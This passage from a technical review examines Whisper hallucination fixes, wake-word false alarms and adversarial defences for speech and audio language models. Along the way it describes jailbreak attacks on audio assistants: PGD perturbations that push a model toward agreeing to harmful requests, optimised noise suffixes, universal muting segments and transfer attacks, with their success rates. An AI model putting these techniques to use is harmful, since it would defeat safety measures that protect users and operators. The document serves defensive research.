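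Mesolitica's other Malay fine-tune is a bigger problem for this explanation. It wrote words for 76.0% of the non-speech clips, so it had hardly learned to stay silent, yet it recovered even fewer phrases (31.3%). The claim in Zolkepli's abstract that the quietest model recovers the fewest phrases is therefore wrong. Much of the damage to phrase recovery may come from specialising in one language. The deleted repetitions are better evidence of suppression, because the quieter fine-tune wrote nothing where it should have written words.

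### Adding the phrases as real speech

Zolkepli's own training runs provide a cleaner test. They start from large-v3 and use recordings without speech, some ordinary speech and some repeated speech. One version of the training set also includes 22,845 synthetic clips of a voice saying a commonly hallucinated phrase, with that phrase as the transcript. The correct output is then "thank you for watching" when a voice says it, and an empty transcript when there is no speech. A model that always favoured stopping would get the spoken phrases wrong, so it has to use the audio to get both right.

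Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models, using identical settings within each pair but giving the spoken phrases to only one model. Zolkepli then tested them on 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector had found no voice. The model trained with the phrases wrote words for fewer of these recordings in 31 pairs, and it recovered more of the phrases in the test in 32. The median differences were 11.8 and 18.6 percentage points, respectively. Every run lasted for 16,000 clips, so including the phrases reduced the number of clips with empty transcripts from about 12,300 to about 7,500, yet the model usually wrote words for fewer of the recordings without a detected voice.

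Three of the pairs show the range of results. The last column gives the character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, averaged over 58 languages.

| Model | Words on voice-free recordings | Spoken phrases recovered | English word error rate | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Pair A, without phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
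| Pair A, with phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| Pair B, without phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Pair B, with phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Pair C, without phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| Pair C, with phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |

Zolkepli's preferred model is the one in pair B with the phrases. It also cut the share of room-tone clips with words from 61.9% to 2.4%, or one clip out of 42. Only in pairs B and C was the model without the phrases quieter. Both of those quieter models did so at the expense of spoken phrases, which they recovered poorly, but only the one in pair C did much worse on English audiobooks. That model would have ranked best of all 66 on a test of hallucination alone.

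To support the claim that the phrases always help, Zolkepli excludes every pair in which either model has an English word error rate above 4.0%, and calls the remaining 30 pairs the only ones that anybody would ship. The phrases made the model quieter in all 30. But the limit also excludes the preferred model, because pair B is at 4.1%. Pair A has the quietest model with phrases among those that meet the limit, and it still wrote words for 61.1% of the voice-free recordings.

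The experiment does not show why the phrases help. Adding them raised the share of training clips that contain speech from 23% to 53%, and the added speech was in many languages. A third version, with the same number of clips of unrelated speech, would have shown whether the hallucinated phrases matter or any speech would do. All 66 runs included 2,514 clips of repeated speech with correct transcripts, and none of the resulting models left out repeated speech in more than 0.6% of test clips, whether or not they were trained on the phrases. Models therefore seem to keep the kinds of speech that the training set contains. This would also explain part of the gain in recovery, because the test phrases come from the same list and the same speech synthesisers as the training phrases.

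The result also depended on which parts of the model Zolkepli trained. With the phrases in the training set, adapting the feed-forward layers (which process each position separately) as well as the attention layers made the model quieter in all 15 comparisons. Training the attention layers alone had little effect, which seems to contradict Calm-Whisper. But Wang and colleagues trained only with empty transcripts, made five passes over their data and tested on different sounds, so both findings could be right.

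### What remains after training

Even Zolkepli's preferred model wrote words for 47.8% of the real voice-free recordings. Zolkepli had collected these recordings by looking for failures of large-v3, so they are harder than average, and the figure doesn't predict how often the model would fail in an office or a call centre. OpenAI's other two versions in the benchmark also wrote something for every one of them, so the recordings are not hard only for large-v3. The preferred model failed this often even though its training set contained about 3,600 similar clips from the same search, with no source recording shared between the training and test sets.

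All 66 models also did worse than the original across the 58 languages. The best had an average character error rate of 38.1%, against 30.5% before training. Accuracy in English hardly changed in most runs, so a test in English alone would have missed the loss. The average exaggerates the harm to a typical language, because it depends heavily on languages such as Amharic and Khmer, which Whisper could not transcribe even before this training. Zolkepli suspects that the short training and the emphasis on Malay caused the loss, but has not yet tried a longer run.

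Aparin and colleagues found a similar pattern without training the model. The setting that brought large-v3's hallucination rate closest to Calm-Whisper's raised the word error rate on clear English speech from 2.11% to 3.70%. It raised the character error rate on one collection of Chinese speech much more, from 10.54% to 66.24%. Part of the increase on Chinese came from the tool they used to change the representations, which had not been trained on Chinese speech. Wang and colleagues tested Calm-Whisper only on English, so its effect on other languages is unknown.

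For ordinary sounds, a separate speech detector in front of the recogniser may be the better remedy. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's comparison, one reduced Whisper's average hallucination rate to 5.24% and rejected none of the audiobook recordings. Wang and colleagues object that Silero, a popular detector, correctly classified only 61% of clips in a collection of environmental sounds. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, however, Silero cut detected hallucinations in speech with added sounds from 21.3% to 0.2%. Zolkepli argues that remedies outside the model's weights are lost when a company changes the software around the model. This is true of Whisper's built-in checks, but a detector that runs before the model can be placed in front of any software. Zolkepli used Silero to select the voice-free recordings, so running it in front of the original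 Whisper would have blocked nearly all of them.

### Detectors that wake to the wrong word

Researchers have used this kind of training for longer on wake-word detectors, the small models that listen for a phrase such as "Alexa" and switch a voice assistant on. Similar-sounding words can set these detectors off by mistake. Such words are spoken, so they are not strictly non-linguistic, though many are nonsense to a listener. Training again pairs the misleading sound with the correct response, which here is to do nothing. But a detector must also respond to the real wake word, so its training data normally contain both kinds of sound, and researchers routinely count missed wake words as well as false alarms.

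*FakeWake* (2021) systematically studied how innocent-sounding words set off voice assistants, and introduced the first generator of such words. Training on words easily confused with the wake word has looked more effective in tests on synthetic speech than in tests on recorded human voices. *Training Wake Word Detection with Synthesized Speech Data on Confusion Words* (2020) tested on synthetic versions of confusing words and reports that its error measure fell from 100 to 0.083. *Generating Adversarial Samples For Training Wake-up Word Detection Systems Against Confusing Words* (2022) used real recordings of such words, and its best system still missed 16.87% of wake words at a setting that allowed 20 false alarms an hour. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about results based only on synthetic voices.

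Zhang, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *GraphemeAug*, measured transfer in both directions between synthetic and natural misleading phrases. They trained one detector for "Hey Google" on misspellings such as "Hey Poogle" and "Hevy Gologlu", read out by a speech synthesiser, and another on 3,779 natural phrases that people might confuse with the wake word. Their score is the chance that the detector rates a real wake word higher than a misleading phrase.

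| Misleading phrases in training | Score against nonsense words | Score against natural phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| Nonsense words, one letter changed | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Natural phrases | 91.7% | 99.0% |

Training on nonsense words protected against natural phrases as well as training on the phrases themselves did. But the detector became worse at rejecting nonsense words when it was trained on natural phrases than it had been with no such training. Variety seems to be part of the reason. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of different nonsense words in training from 10 to 10,000, the remaining error against new ones fell by 58%. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because the detector trained on one-letter changes to the wake word had only 433 different words to learn from, far fewer than there were natural phrases. Systematic changes to the wake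 word may cover the words similar to it more evenly than phrases chosen because people are likely to say them.

The benefit can also depend on details unrelated to the words, such as the length of the recording. In *LLM-Synth4KWS*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for wake words chosen by the user on groups of words that share a vowel. Errors between similar words fell by 11.3% on one benchmark, although detection was slightly worse at strict settings, where fewer than 1% of wrong words get through. On a second benchmark, errors between similar words fell by 12.5% for recordings of about one second, the length used in training. Zhu and colleagues found no improvement on the full second benchmark, where the average recording lasts 0.63 seconds.

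## Adversarial training on perturbed waveforms

Adversarial training uses the model's own gradient to compute changes to the audio that cause errors, so it is not limited to the rain, traffic and café noise that somebody happened to record. Some early work on speech used it to improve recognition in everyday noise, not to defend against attackers. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* moved each training example one step in the direction that raised the loss and kept the correct label. The average word error rate on a standard test of noisy speech fell from 11.05% to 9.49%, while on clean recordings it rose slightly, from 3.21% to 3.51%. The paper did not test the improved recogniser against attacks, so its results are not evidence about security.

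Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) attacked their adversarially trained recogniser in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*. On perturbed recordings of talks, it had a word error rate of 59.9%, compared with 92.2% for a conventionally trained recogniser. Its error rate on unaltered talks was also lower, at 16.6% compared with 18.3%. But the conventional recogniser was a published model with nearly four times as many parameters, and they did not train their own smaller network without attacks for comparison, so the difference may not all come from the adversarial training. They also altered the spectrogram instead of the waveform, and an altered spectrogram may not correspond to any playable sound.

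Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) perturbed the waveform itself in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*. Their network identified which of 251 people was reading aloud, and the table gives the share of recordings it got right.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on one-step attacks | Training on ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 82% | 92% |
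| One step | 25% | 20% | 73% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Smallest total change | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Training on one-step attacks lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 percentage points and gave no protection, even against the one-step attack. Training on PGD lowered it by two points and did protect the model, including against an attack with ten times as many steps. It failed against the attack in the last row, which searches for the smallest total change to the waveform that produces a wrong answer. This attack is from a different family than those used in training, where Jati and colleagues limited the largest change to any single reading. The test is a little harsh on the defence, though, because the attack has no fixed size limit and can make a larger change whenever a small one fails.

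Jati and colleagues did not have the compute for more than ten attack steps per training example, even though their network had only about 219,000 parameters. The language model inside an audio language model has billions.

### Random noise as a cheaper defence

That drawback discouraged researchers when they began to study jailbreaks of audio language models. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) called adversarial training impractical for large language models and instead added random noise to every incoming recording. The noise may ruin the attack but leave the speech intact, because an optimised perturbation depends on fairly precise values, while a good speech encoder tolerates a little noise.

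Adding noise to the audio worked well against an attacker who did not know about it. Peri and colleagues used recordings of people reading harmful questions, and their white-box attack jailbroke four models 90% to 94% of the time. Noise with a millionth of the speech's energy cut the success rate to between 3% and 8%, and with louder noise the rate never exceeded 4.4%.

This protection also makes models less helpful to harmless users. With the faintest noise, the share of 100 harmless spoken questions that got a helpful answer fell from 79% to 70% for one model and from 81% to 73% for another. Peri and colleagues call this loss minimal, which seems generous. Random noise alone can also jailbreak a model. SpeechGPT had answered 158 of the harmful recordings safely, but it gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of them when noise was added and each was tried three times.

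Peri and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on one of the models. It succeeded 90.9% of the time without the defence and 68.2% with it. To reach 68.2%, the attacker needed a perturbation with about a tenth of the speech's energy, compared with about a millionth without the defence, and anybody in the room would notice it. This matters if the attacker has to hide the sound from the device's owner. People who want to jailbreak their own assistant don't have to hide it, so the noise is only a modest obstacle to them. The attack stopped after 100 steps, and Peri and colleagues acknowledge that a more persistent attacker could do better.

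Adding the noise to the training data protects less. When Jati and colleagues tried this with white noise, accuracy under the one-step attack fell from 25% to 17%. Attacks still mostly succeeded against the noise-trained recognisers that Pizzi and colleagues tested, but two of the four designs required perturbations 3 to 4 decibels louder. For a third design, varying only the speed of the training speech raised the required perturbation by almost 6 decibels, but adding noise and reverberation as well removed the whole gain. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of these effects.

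### Training a model to refuse under attack

Alexos and colleagues, five of whom had worked on *SpeechGuard*, returned to adversarial training in 2025 and made it computationally practical by attacking only a small set of harmful requests. Their model takes a spoken question and answers in text. It has the usual encoder, adapter and language model. The encoder is a 24-layer Conformer, a design that combines attention with filters for local patterns. The adapter shortens the sequence of vectors, because a spoken sentence produces far more of them than its text has tokens. The language model is Google's FLAN-T5, with either 800 million or 3 billion parameters.

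Alexos and colleagues first taught the model to transcribe 960 hours of audiobooks, then to answer 160,000 harmless questions read aloud by a speech synthesiser, about 150 hours of audio. This base model has had no safety training. They add the defence in a final stage of 100 epochs (passes through a dataset) that alternates between harmful and harmless requests.

The harmful set has 6,600 synthetic recordings and lasts only four hours. Each request comes with two written answers, one that agrees to help and one that refuses. In an adversarial epoch, the trainer does the following with each batch of recordings:

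1. PGD alters the waveforms in 30 steps for the smaller model or 50 for the larger one. Each step is meant to make the current model more likely to agree.
2. The trainer keeps the altered waveforms but attaches the refusals as the correct answers.
3. An ordinary training update makes the model more likely to refuse when it receives those waveforms.

In the epochs between, the model practises giving helpful answers to unaltered harmless questions, which is meant to stop it from learning to refuse everything. One can write the whole procedure as

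$$\delta^{*}\approx\arg\min_{\delta}\,L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{agree}}\big)$$

$$\min_\theta\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{*}),\,y_{\text{refuse}}\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y_{\text{help}}\big)\Big]$$

The first line is the attack, and the second is the training, which changes the weights θ while holding δ* fixed. The sum is shorthand for the alternating epochs.

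The objective printed in the paper contains only the loss for agreeing, so taken literally, it would train the model to comply with harmful requests. The algorithm printed beside it includes the refusal step and is clearly what Alexos and colleagues ran. The algorithm also has a mistake, because with the setting they report, its test for choosing the epoch type would make every epoch adversarial. The harmless epochs must have taken place, since the text describes strict alternation between the two types and the amount of harmless data strongly affected the results.

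The procedure also differs from standard adversarial training, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the trainer minimises. Here the attacker tries to make the model agree to a request, while the trainer teaches it to refuse. These aims usually conflict but are not exact opposites, because a model can do neither and simply start on a harmful explanation with no preamble. The training searches only for perturbations that lead to agreement, so any protection against other perturbations is incidental.

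Alexos and colleagues also dropped PGD's size limit, arguing that the perturbations stayed barely audible without it, at more than 50 decibels below the speech. Without the limit, only the number and size of the steps restrict the attack. In their strongest setting, each step changes a reading by 0.001, so a single reading could change by up to 0.05 over 50 steps. The 50-decibel figure is hard to reconcile with this setting. If the readings run from −1 to 1, as is usual, the speech would need an average level of about 0.3 to be 50 decibels above a single step, and ordinary speech is much quieter than that, so the figure probably describes weaker settings.

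Training requires less computation because the harmful set is small. For the larger model, each harmful recording needs about 50 passes through the network to build the perturbation and one more to learn from it. Four hours of harmful speech therefore require roughly as much computation as 204 hours of ordinary training, not much more than an epoch on the 150 hours of harmless speech. Attacking the harmless recordings as well would have raised the total to about 7,800 hours for each pair of epochs. Alexos and colleagues also trained only small matrices added to the network, and eight graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each were enough. Feng and colleagues still list heavy computation and the need for large-scale data as weaknesses of defences that retrain the model, and they did not test any such defence themselves.

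### The results and how far to trust them

The test used 66 synthetic harmful questions that were not in the training data. Alexos and colleagues attacked each model with 50 steps of PGD, using that model's own gradient, and had another language model judge whether each answer was safe and whether it was relevant to the question. They compared adversarial training with the base model and with ordinary safety tuning on the same harmful requests.

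| Language model | Training | Harmless clips | Safe under attack | Relevant | Steps per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | Base | 160,000 | 4.5% | 53% | 5 |
| 800 million | Safety-tuned | 160,000 | 7.6% | 69% | 13 |
| 800 million | Adversarial | 25,000 | 25.8% | 75% | 18 |
| 800 million | Adversarial | 50,000 | 33.3% | 79% | 19 |
| 800 million | Adversarial | 160,000 | 19.7% | 81% | 14 |
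| 3 billion | Base | 160,000 | 12.1% | 78% | 8 |
| 3 billion | Safety-tuned | 160,000 | 48.5% | 83% | 17 |
| 3 billion | Adversarial | 25,000 | 18.2% | 77% | 19 |
| 3 billion | Adversarial | 50,000 | 60.6% | 84% | 23 |
| 3 billion | Adversarial | 160,000 | 71.2% | 86% | 19 |

Without an attack, ordinary safety tuning raised the larger model's safety rate from 59.1% to 97.0%, and adversarial training raised it to 100%. The smaller model's rate rose from 48.4% to 85.3% with safety tuning and to 90.7% with adversarial training. The two methods differed much more under attack, and for the larger model the gap was widest at full strength. When the attack's steps were a twentieth of their full size, the safety-tuned model was safe 81.2% of the time and the adversarially trained one 93.9%.

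The amount of harmless data mattered as much as the attacks did. With 25,000 harmless clips, the larger model was far less safe than after ordinary safety tuning, but with all 160,000 it was much safer. Alexos and colleagues conclude that large models benefit from more harmless data and that small ones may overfit to it. The claim about large models is well supported, since the larger model's safe answers rose from 12 to 40 to 47 as harmless data increased. The smaller model gave 17, 22 and 13 safe answers, and differences of that size could be due to chance.

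The main result is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The rate of safe answers rose from 48.5% (32 of 66) to 71.2% (47 of 66), with 95% confidence intervals of about 37% to 60% and about 59% to 81%. The gain could be from about 6 to 39 percentage points. The abstract's improvement of up to 300% refers to the smaller model, which went from 5 safe answers to 22, with two thirds of the attacks still succeeding.

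When Alexos and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 100 answers, it also missed 35% of those that people had called unsafe. If it missed the same share for every model and raised no false alarms, the larger model's true safety rates would be about 56% after adversarial training and 21% after safety tuning, which would make the gain bigger. But the same correction would make more than 100% of the base model's answers unsafe, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Alexos and colleagues argue that using one judge for all the models keeps the comparison fair, but this is true only if the judge errs equally often on each model. Peri and colleagues found answers that opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content, which a judge could easily misread. If one type of training produces more of these answers, the comparison is biased.

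The comparison also may not isolate the effect of the perturbations. The safety-tuned model apparently spent its 100 extra epochs on harmful requests alone, while the adversarially trained model alternated them with harmless ones. Since the harmless data had such a large effect, some of the gain may come from the alternation. A third model, trained with the same alternation on unaltered requests, would have shown whether it did.

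Alexos and colleagues measured relevance on answers to the harmful questions, so it doesn't show whether the models stayed useful. If their judge followed the *SpeechGuard* rules, a refusal counted as relevant, and a model that refused every request would score 100% on both safety and relevance. They did not report how often the trained models refused harmless questions, so their results don't show how much the training reduced the models' usefulness.

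The number of steps per successful attack is also weak evidence. For the larger model, it rose only from 17 to 19, and it was also 19 for the version that was safe just 18.2% of the time.

A stronger attack might have lowered all of these safety rates. Peri and colleagues jailbroke a safety-tuned model built on the same version of FLAN-T5 more than 90% of the time. The attack in the later study used steps a hundred times larger, but drew unsafe answers from the safety-tuned model only 51.5% of the time. The models, questions and judges differ, but the attack with larger steps should have succeeded more often. More steps would probably not have strengthened it, because the success rate levelled off by about 100 steps for most of the models, but a different target answer might have.

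Training and testing used the same attack, with the same step size and kind of target. For the larger model, the number of steps was also the same. Only the test questions were new, so the study does not measure transfer to unseen attacks.

### Recognisers and attacks made on a public model

Alexos and colleagues attacked the trained model directly. Two recent studies of speech recognisers instead concentrate on a weaker attacker, who prepares the perturbation on a public model and then plays it to a private one. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this threat is realistic because many organisations adapt a public recogniser such as Whisper to their own language and keep the result private. Across three languages and four recognisers, perturbations made on the public model raised the adapted models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Adapting the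 model with up to 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the weakness.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tested four types of adversarial training on the small version of Whisper. They generated the attacks using the original model, then tested the trained models on them. For English audiobooks, the word error rate under PGD fell from 61.1% to between 8.1% and 9.8%, with a fairly small increase in the error on clean recordings, from 4.75% to about 5.8%. But plain PGD often produces perturbations that work poorly on other models, so its low error rates partly reflect a weak attack. Against an attack designed to transfer better, the trained models had error rates between 30% and 39%.

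Nafez and colleagues found that standard adversarial training left the error too high for practical use, and blame its breadth. They compare it with a narrower method that trains the private model only on perturbations made against the public one. For small perturbations, the two methods minimise approximately

$$\text{standard:}\quad L_t(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_t(x)\|_q$$

$$\text{narrow:}\quad L_t(x)+\varepsilon\,\nabla_x L_t(x)\cdot u_b(x)$$

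averaged over the training data. L_t is the private model's loss, and ∇L_t describes how that loss responds to changes in the recording x. The double bars measure the overall size of this response, while u_b is the direction of change that does most damage to the public model. The standard method penalises sensitivity in every direction. The narrow one penalises it in a single direction for each recording, which is an easier task. The public model also never changes, so in principle the trainer could compute these perturbations once and reuse them.

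The narrow method worked better against attacks made on the public model but gave limited protection against an adaptive attacker, who can apply the same defence to a copy of the public model, using other data, and make perturbations on that copy. To counter this, Nafez and colleagues added perturbations that combine the gradients of both models, and a penalty that keeps the internal representations of attacked speech close to those of clean speech. The mixed perturbations help against the adaptive attacker but somewhat weaken protection against the simple attack, and the penalty restores part of it. The full method lowered the average word error rate under the simple attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, still above the 16.4% for clean speech.

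### Short segments that work on any recording

These methods all train models on perturbations tailored to individual recordings. The muting segments described earlier are more practical for an attacker, because one short sound works on almost any speech that follows it. No published study appears to have trained a speech model on them. Ma and colleagues, who made muting segments for audio language models, called for better defences in their 2025 paper.

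The closest thing to a test is Liao and colleagues' experiment, which includes a muting segment among its attacks. The segment gave the original small Whisper an error rate of 99.5%. After any of the four types of adversarial training, the rate was about 6%, barely higher than on clean recordings. The training methods target perturbations added to the speech, so the low rate looks like almost complete protection against an unseen attack.

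A simpler explanation is that Liao and colleagues had fitted the segment to the original Whisper, and it no longer matched the retrained model. Earlier work had found that a segment made for one Whisper model rarely silences another. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies and involves no learning, also cut the error to 7.5%. Retraining on clean speech alone might have broken the segment, but Liao and colleagues did not test this, and Nafez and colleagues' results show that perturbations made for single recordings can survive extensive retraining. Liao and colleagues also did not search for a new segment against the trained models, which an attacker with access to them would do.

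Training on these segments would need a different search. If s is a segment placed before a recording x, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(s\,\|\,x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where s ‖ x means that the segment plays first and y is the normal transcript of the speech. In the standard formula, the maximum sits inside the average, so every recording gets its own perturbation. Here one segment has to work on all of them, and the search must run over many recordings before it finds one. The trainer could then use that segment on every recording in the next round of training, which would spread the cost. But a segment that stops working after a modest change to the weights would soon be useless as a training example, and the trainer would have to keep searching for new ones.

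## Adversarial training on a model's internal representations

Adversarial training on waveforms requires repeatedly finding sounds that make the current model fail, and each search covers only one way of producing them. Perturbing the model's internal representations avoids this search. Very different sounds may cause failures through similar changes inside the network. If a burst of static and a faint perturbation both push the representation of a harmful question in much the same direction, a model that still refuses after the worst such push should withstand both, along with other sounds that nobody thought of during training.

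To make this precise, let h(x) be the model's representation of a recording x at some layer, and let g be the rest of the network. Latent adversarial training ("latent" here means internal) solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where δ is now a change to the representation and ρ limits its size. A sound s added to the recording shifts the representation by h(x + s) − h(x). If the loss is low for every δ up to size ρ, it is also low for every sound that causes a shift of at most ρ, however the attacker made it. A loud half-second burst and a barely audible layer of noise can therefore belong to the same set. Whether real attacks cause shifts that small is an empirical question, and part of the training may be spent on shifts that no sound could cause.

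### Evidence from images and text

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on attacks left out of training. They trained an image classifier with perturbations to a hidden layer, then attacked it in 18 other ways. Across a range of trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness, the improvement was 68% greater than from training on perturbed images. Most versions trained on perturbed images became more vulnerable to the 18 attacks. For a text classifier, the advantage over perturbing the input was only about 1%. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept the one that worked best, so these figures favour the method. They also found the size of a perturbation hard to interpret, because a distance between internal representations has no obvious meaning.

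Their tests did not include jailbreaks, but Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested text models against jailbreaks in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, using a targeted version of the method. The targeted perturbation pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer, whereas the untargeted one only raises the loss on the correct answer. They perturbed Llama-3-8B at its input embeddings and four layers while training it to refuse plain harmful requests.

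The training used no jailbreak prompts, but it helped against them. An attack that supplies the opening words of a harmful answer succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after latent adversarial training. An attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request succeeded 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3% of the time, respectively, so ordinary refusal training had made the model more vulnerable to it. Latent adversarial training also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand.

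The method also needs far less computation than generating attacks. On Llama-2, it used about 700 times fewer passes through the network than a defence that writes new attack text throughout training, and it did as well or better on all but one measure.

### Representation drift in an audio language model

Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rebellion*, applied a similar idea to audio. They trained Qwen2-Audio-7B to write out its reasoning before answering. Their training set had 1,000 harmful requests paired with safety reasoning and safe answers, and 2,000 harmless examples, half arithmetic problems and half general instructions. After ordinary training on this mixture, the model gave no harmful answers to unaltered spoken requests, but it still gave many when the attacker rephrased the request or added a few seconds of optimised noise after it.

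To explain the failures under noise, Huang and colleagues looked at representation drift, which they define as the Euclidean distance between the model's representations of a harmful request with and without the noise. They treat the output of every layer as a representation. They plot the drift as points but give no distances. In the abstract they call the drift significant, but when describing the plot they write that the points drift slightly. The change in output was much clearer. The model never predicted "Sure" as the next word after a plain harmful request, but did so for at least 74% of the requests with noise.

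This does not show that drift usefully explains the jailbreaks, because a network computes its next word from its last layer, so any input that changes the word must also change that layer. It would have been more informative to compare the drift from optimised noise with the drift from ordinary noise that leaves the refusal intact. Huang and colleagues also did not measure drift for rephrased requests, so nothing in the paper shows that the two attacks cause similar drift. They reasonably call the link between drift and jailbreaks a conjecture.

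### The training objective

Ordinary training in this experiment minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one on the safety examples and one on the harmless examples. Rebellion adds a worst-case perturbation to the safety part:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\alpha\,f_\epsilon(w;D_{\text{safety}})+(1-\alpha)\,f(w;D_{\text{benign}})$$

Here w is the model's weights, f is the loss and ε is the perturbation. The coefficient α sets how much the safety examples count, and ρ sets how large the perturbation may be. Huang and colleagues used α = 0.5 and ρ = 10 by default. The attack is untargeted, since ε only has to raise the loss on the safe reasoning and answer. This may be a weakness, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted training protected text models much less than targeted training against some attacks, though about as well against others.

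Rebellion approximates the inner problem with a single step:

$$\epsilon^{*}=\rho\,\frac{\nabla f(w;D_{\text{safety}})}{\|\nabla f(w;D_{\text{safety}})\|}$$

The trainer computes the gradient of the safety loss, rescales it to length ρ and uses the result as the perturbation. It then computes the safety loss again with the perturbation in place, computes the loss on harmless examples and updates the weights. Each update takes three backward passes, compared with two for ordinary training. Alexos and colleagues needed 30 to 50 steps to build each perturbed waveform, so Rebellion takes much less computation, but the perturbation it finds in one step may be further from the worst one.

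### Representations or weights?

Huang and colleagues describe ε as a change to the representations, but their formula appears to change the weights. It uses the gradient of f(w; D), and in their update rule the same notation means the gradient with respect to the weights. They never define f with the subscript ε. For the one-step solution, they cite *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020). That paper's method searches for weights that still work well after a small change to them, and its perturbed loss is L(w + ε).

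An earlier method by the same first author shows how the formula for representations should look. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, wanted a text model to stay safe when users later fine-tune it on harmful data. They add a separate perturbation to the output of each layer and compute it from the gradient with respect to that output:

$$\tilde e_l=e_l+\epsilon_l,\qquad \epsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}L}{\|\nabla_{(e_1,\dots,e_L)}L\|}$$

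where e_l is the output of layer l. The Rebellion code may well do the same, and the size of ρ is a weak clue that it does. Foret and colleagues searched values between 0.01 and 0.5 for changes to weights, while *Vaccine* used values up to 10 for changes to representations.

The two versions are related but do not cover the same shifts. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding E to the matrix gives

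$$(W+E)h=Wh+Eh$$

so a change to the weights also shifts the representation, by Eh. But the same E applies to every recording and every position in it, which ties all the shifts together. A perturbation added directly to the representation can point in any direction. The measured protection is real either way. If the code perturbs the weights, however, the experiment says less about whether training against arbitrary internal shifts works.

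### How well Rebellion resisted two unseen attacks

Huang and colleagues measured the harmful score, the share of answers that a moderation model classified as unsafe. They tested plain requests, rephrased requests and requests followed by about three seconds of optimised noise. Neither the rephrasing nor the noise appeared in training. The table's first three result columns show harmful scores, and the last two show accuracy on harmless questions.

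| Training | Noise suffix | Rephrased | Plain requests | Arithmetic | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00% | 68.55% | 12.31% | 5.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, α = 0.5 | 26.25% | 50.56% | 0% | 36.3% | 43.55% |
| Ordinary, safety examples only | 87.50% | 0.56% | 0% | 18.1% | 28.39% |
| Rebellion, ρ = 1 | 1.25% | 13.39% | 0% | 35.9% | 40.97% |
| Rebellion, ρ = 10 | 1.25% | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 46.13% |
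| Rebellion, ρ = 100 | 28.75% | 0.42% | 4.42% | 39.3% | 38.71% |

At the default setting, Rebellion cut the harmful score from 50.56% to 0% for rephrased requests and from 26.25% to 1.25% for noise, without losing accuracy on harmless questions. All the noise scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that the test used about 80 requests. If so, the number of harmful answers fell from 21 to one, a drop too large to be due to chance in which requests were chosen. Another training run might still give a different result.

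The noise test was also fairly demanding, because Huang and colleagues optimised a new suffix against each trained model, which Liao and colleagues had not done with their muting segment.

Training on safety examples alone almost eliminated harmful answers to rephrased requests, but with the noise suffix the model gave harmful answers 87.5% of the time, nearly as often as before training. A developer who tested the model only with rephrased requests would have thought it safe, even though it was still easy to jailbreak with noise.

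The protection also depends on the value of ρ. At ρ = 1 the model already resisted the noise but still answered some rephrased requests. At ρ = 100 it no longer resisted the noise and even answered some plain harmful requests. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a large perturbation makes the safety loss too hard to minimise. They don't describe a separate set of attacks for choosing ρ, so both attacks may have influenced the choice even though neither was in the training data. The values they tried were also far apart, so it is unclear how carefully someone would have to tune ρ for another model.

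### Longer noise and second thoughts

The protection weakened when the attacker used more noise. The table gives the harmful scores for four suffix lengths.

| Length of noise | Ordinary training | Rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | 26.25% | 1.25% |
| About 6 seconds | 85.00% | 8.75% |
| About 9 seconds | 90.00% | 28.75% |
| About 12 seconds | 90.00% | 32.50% |

An attacker can choose the length, so the fall in attack success from 90% to 32.5% is a better summary of the benefit than the fall from 26.25% to 1.25%. This is a large improvement, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded.

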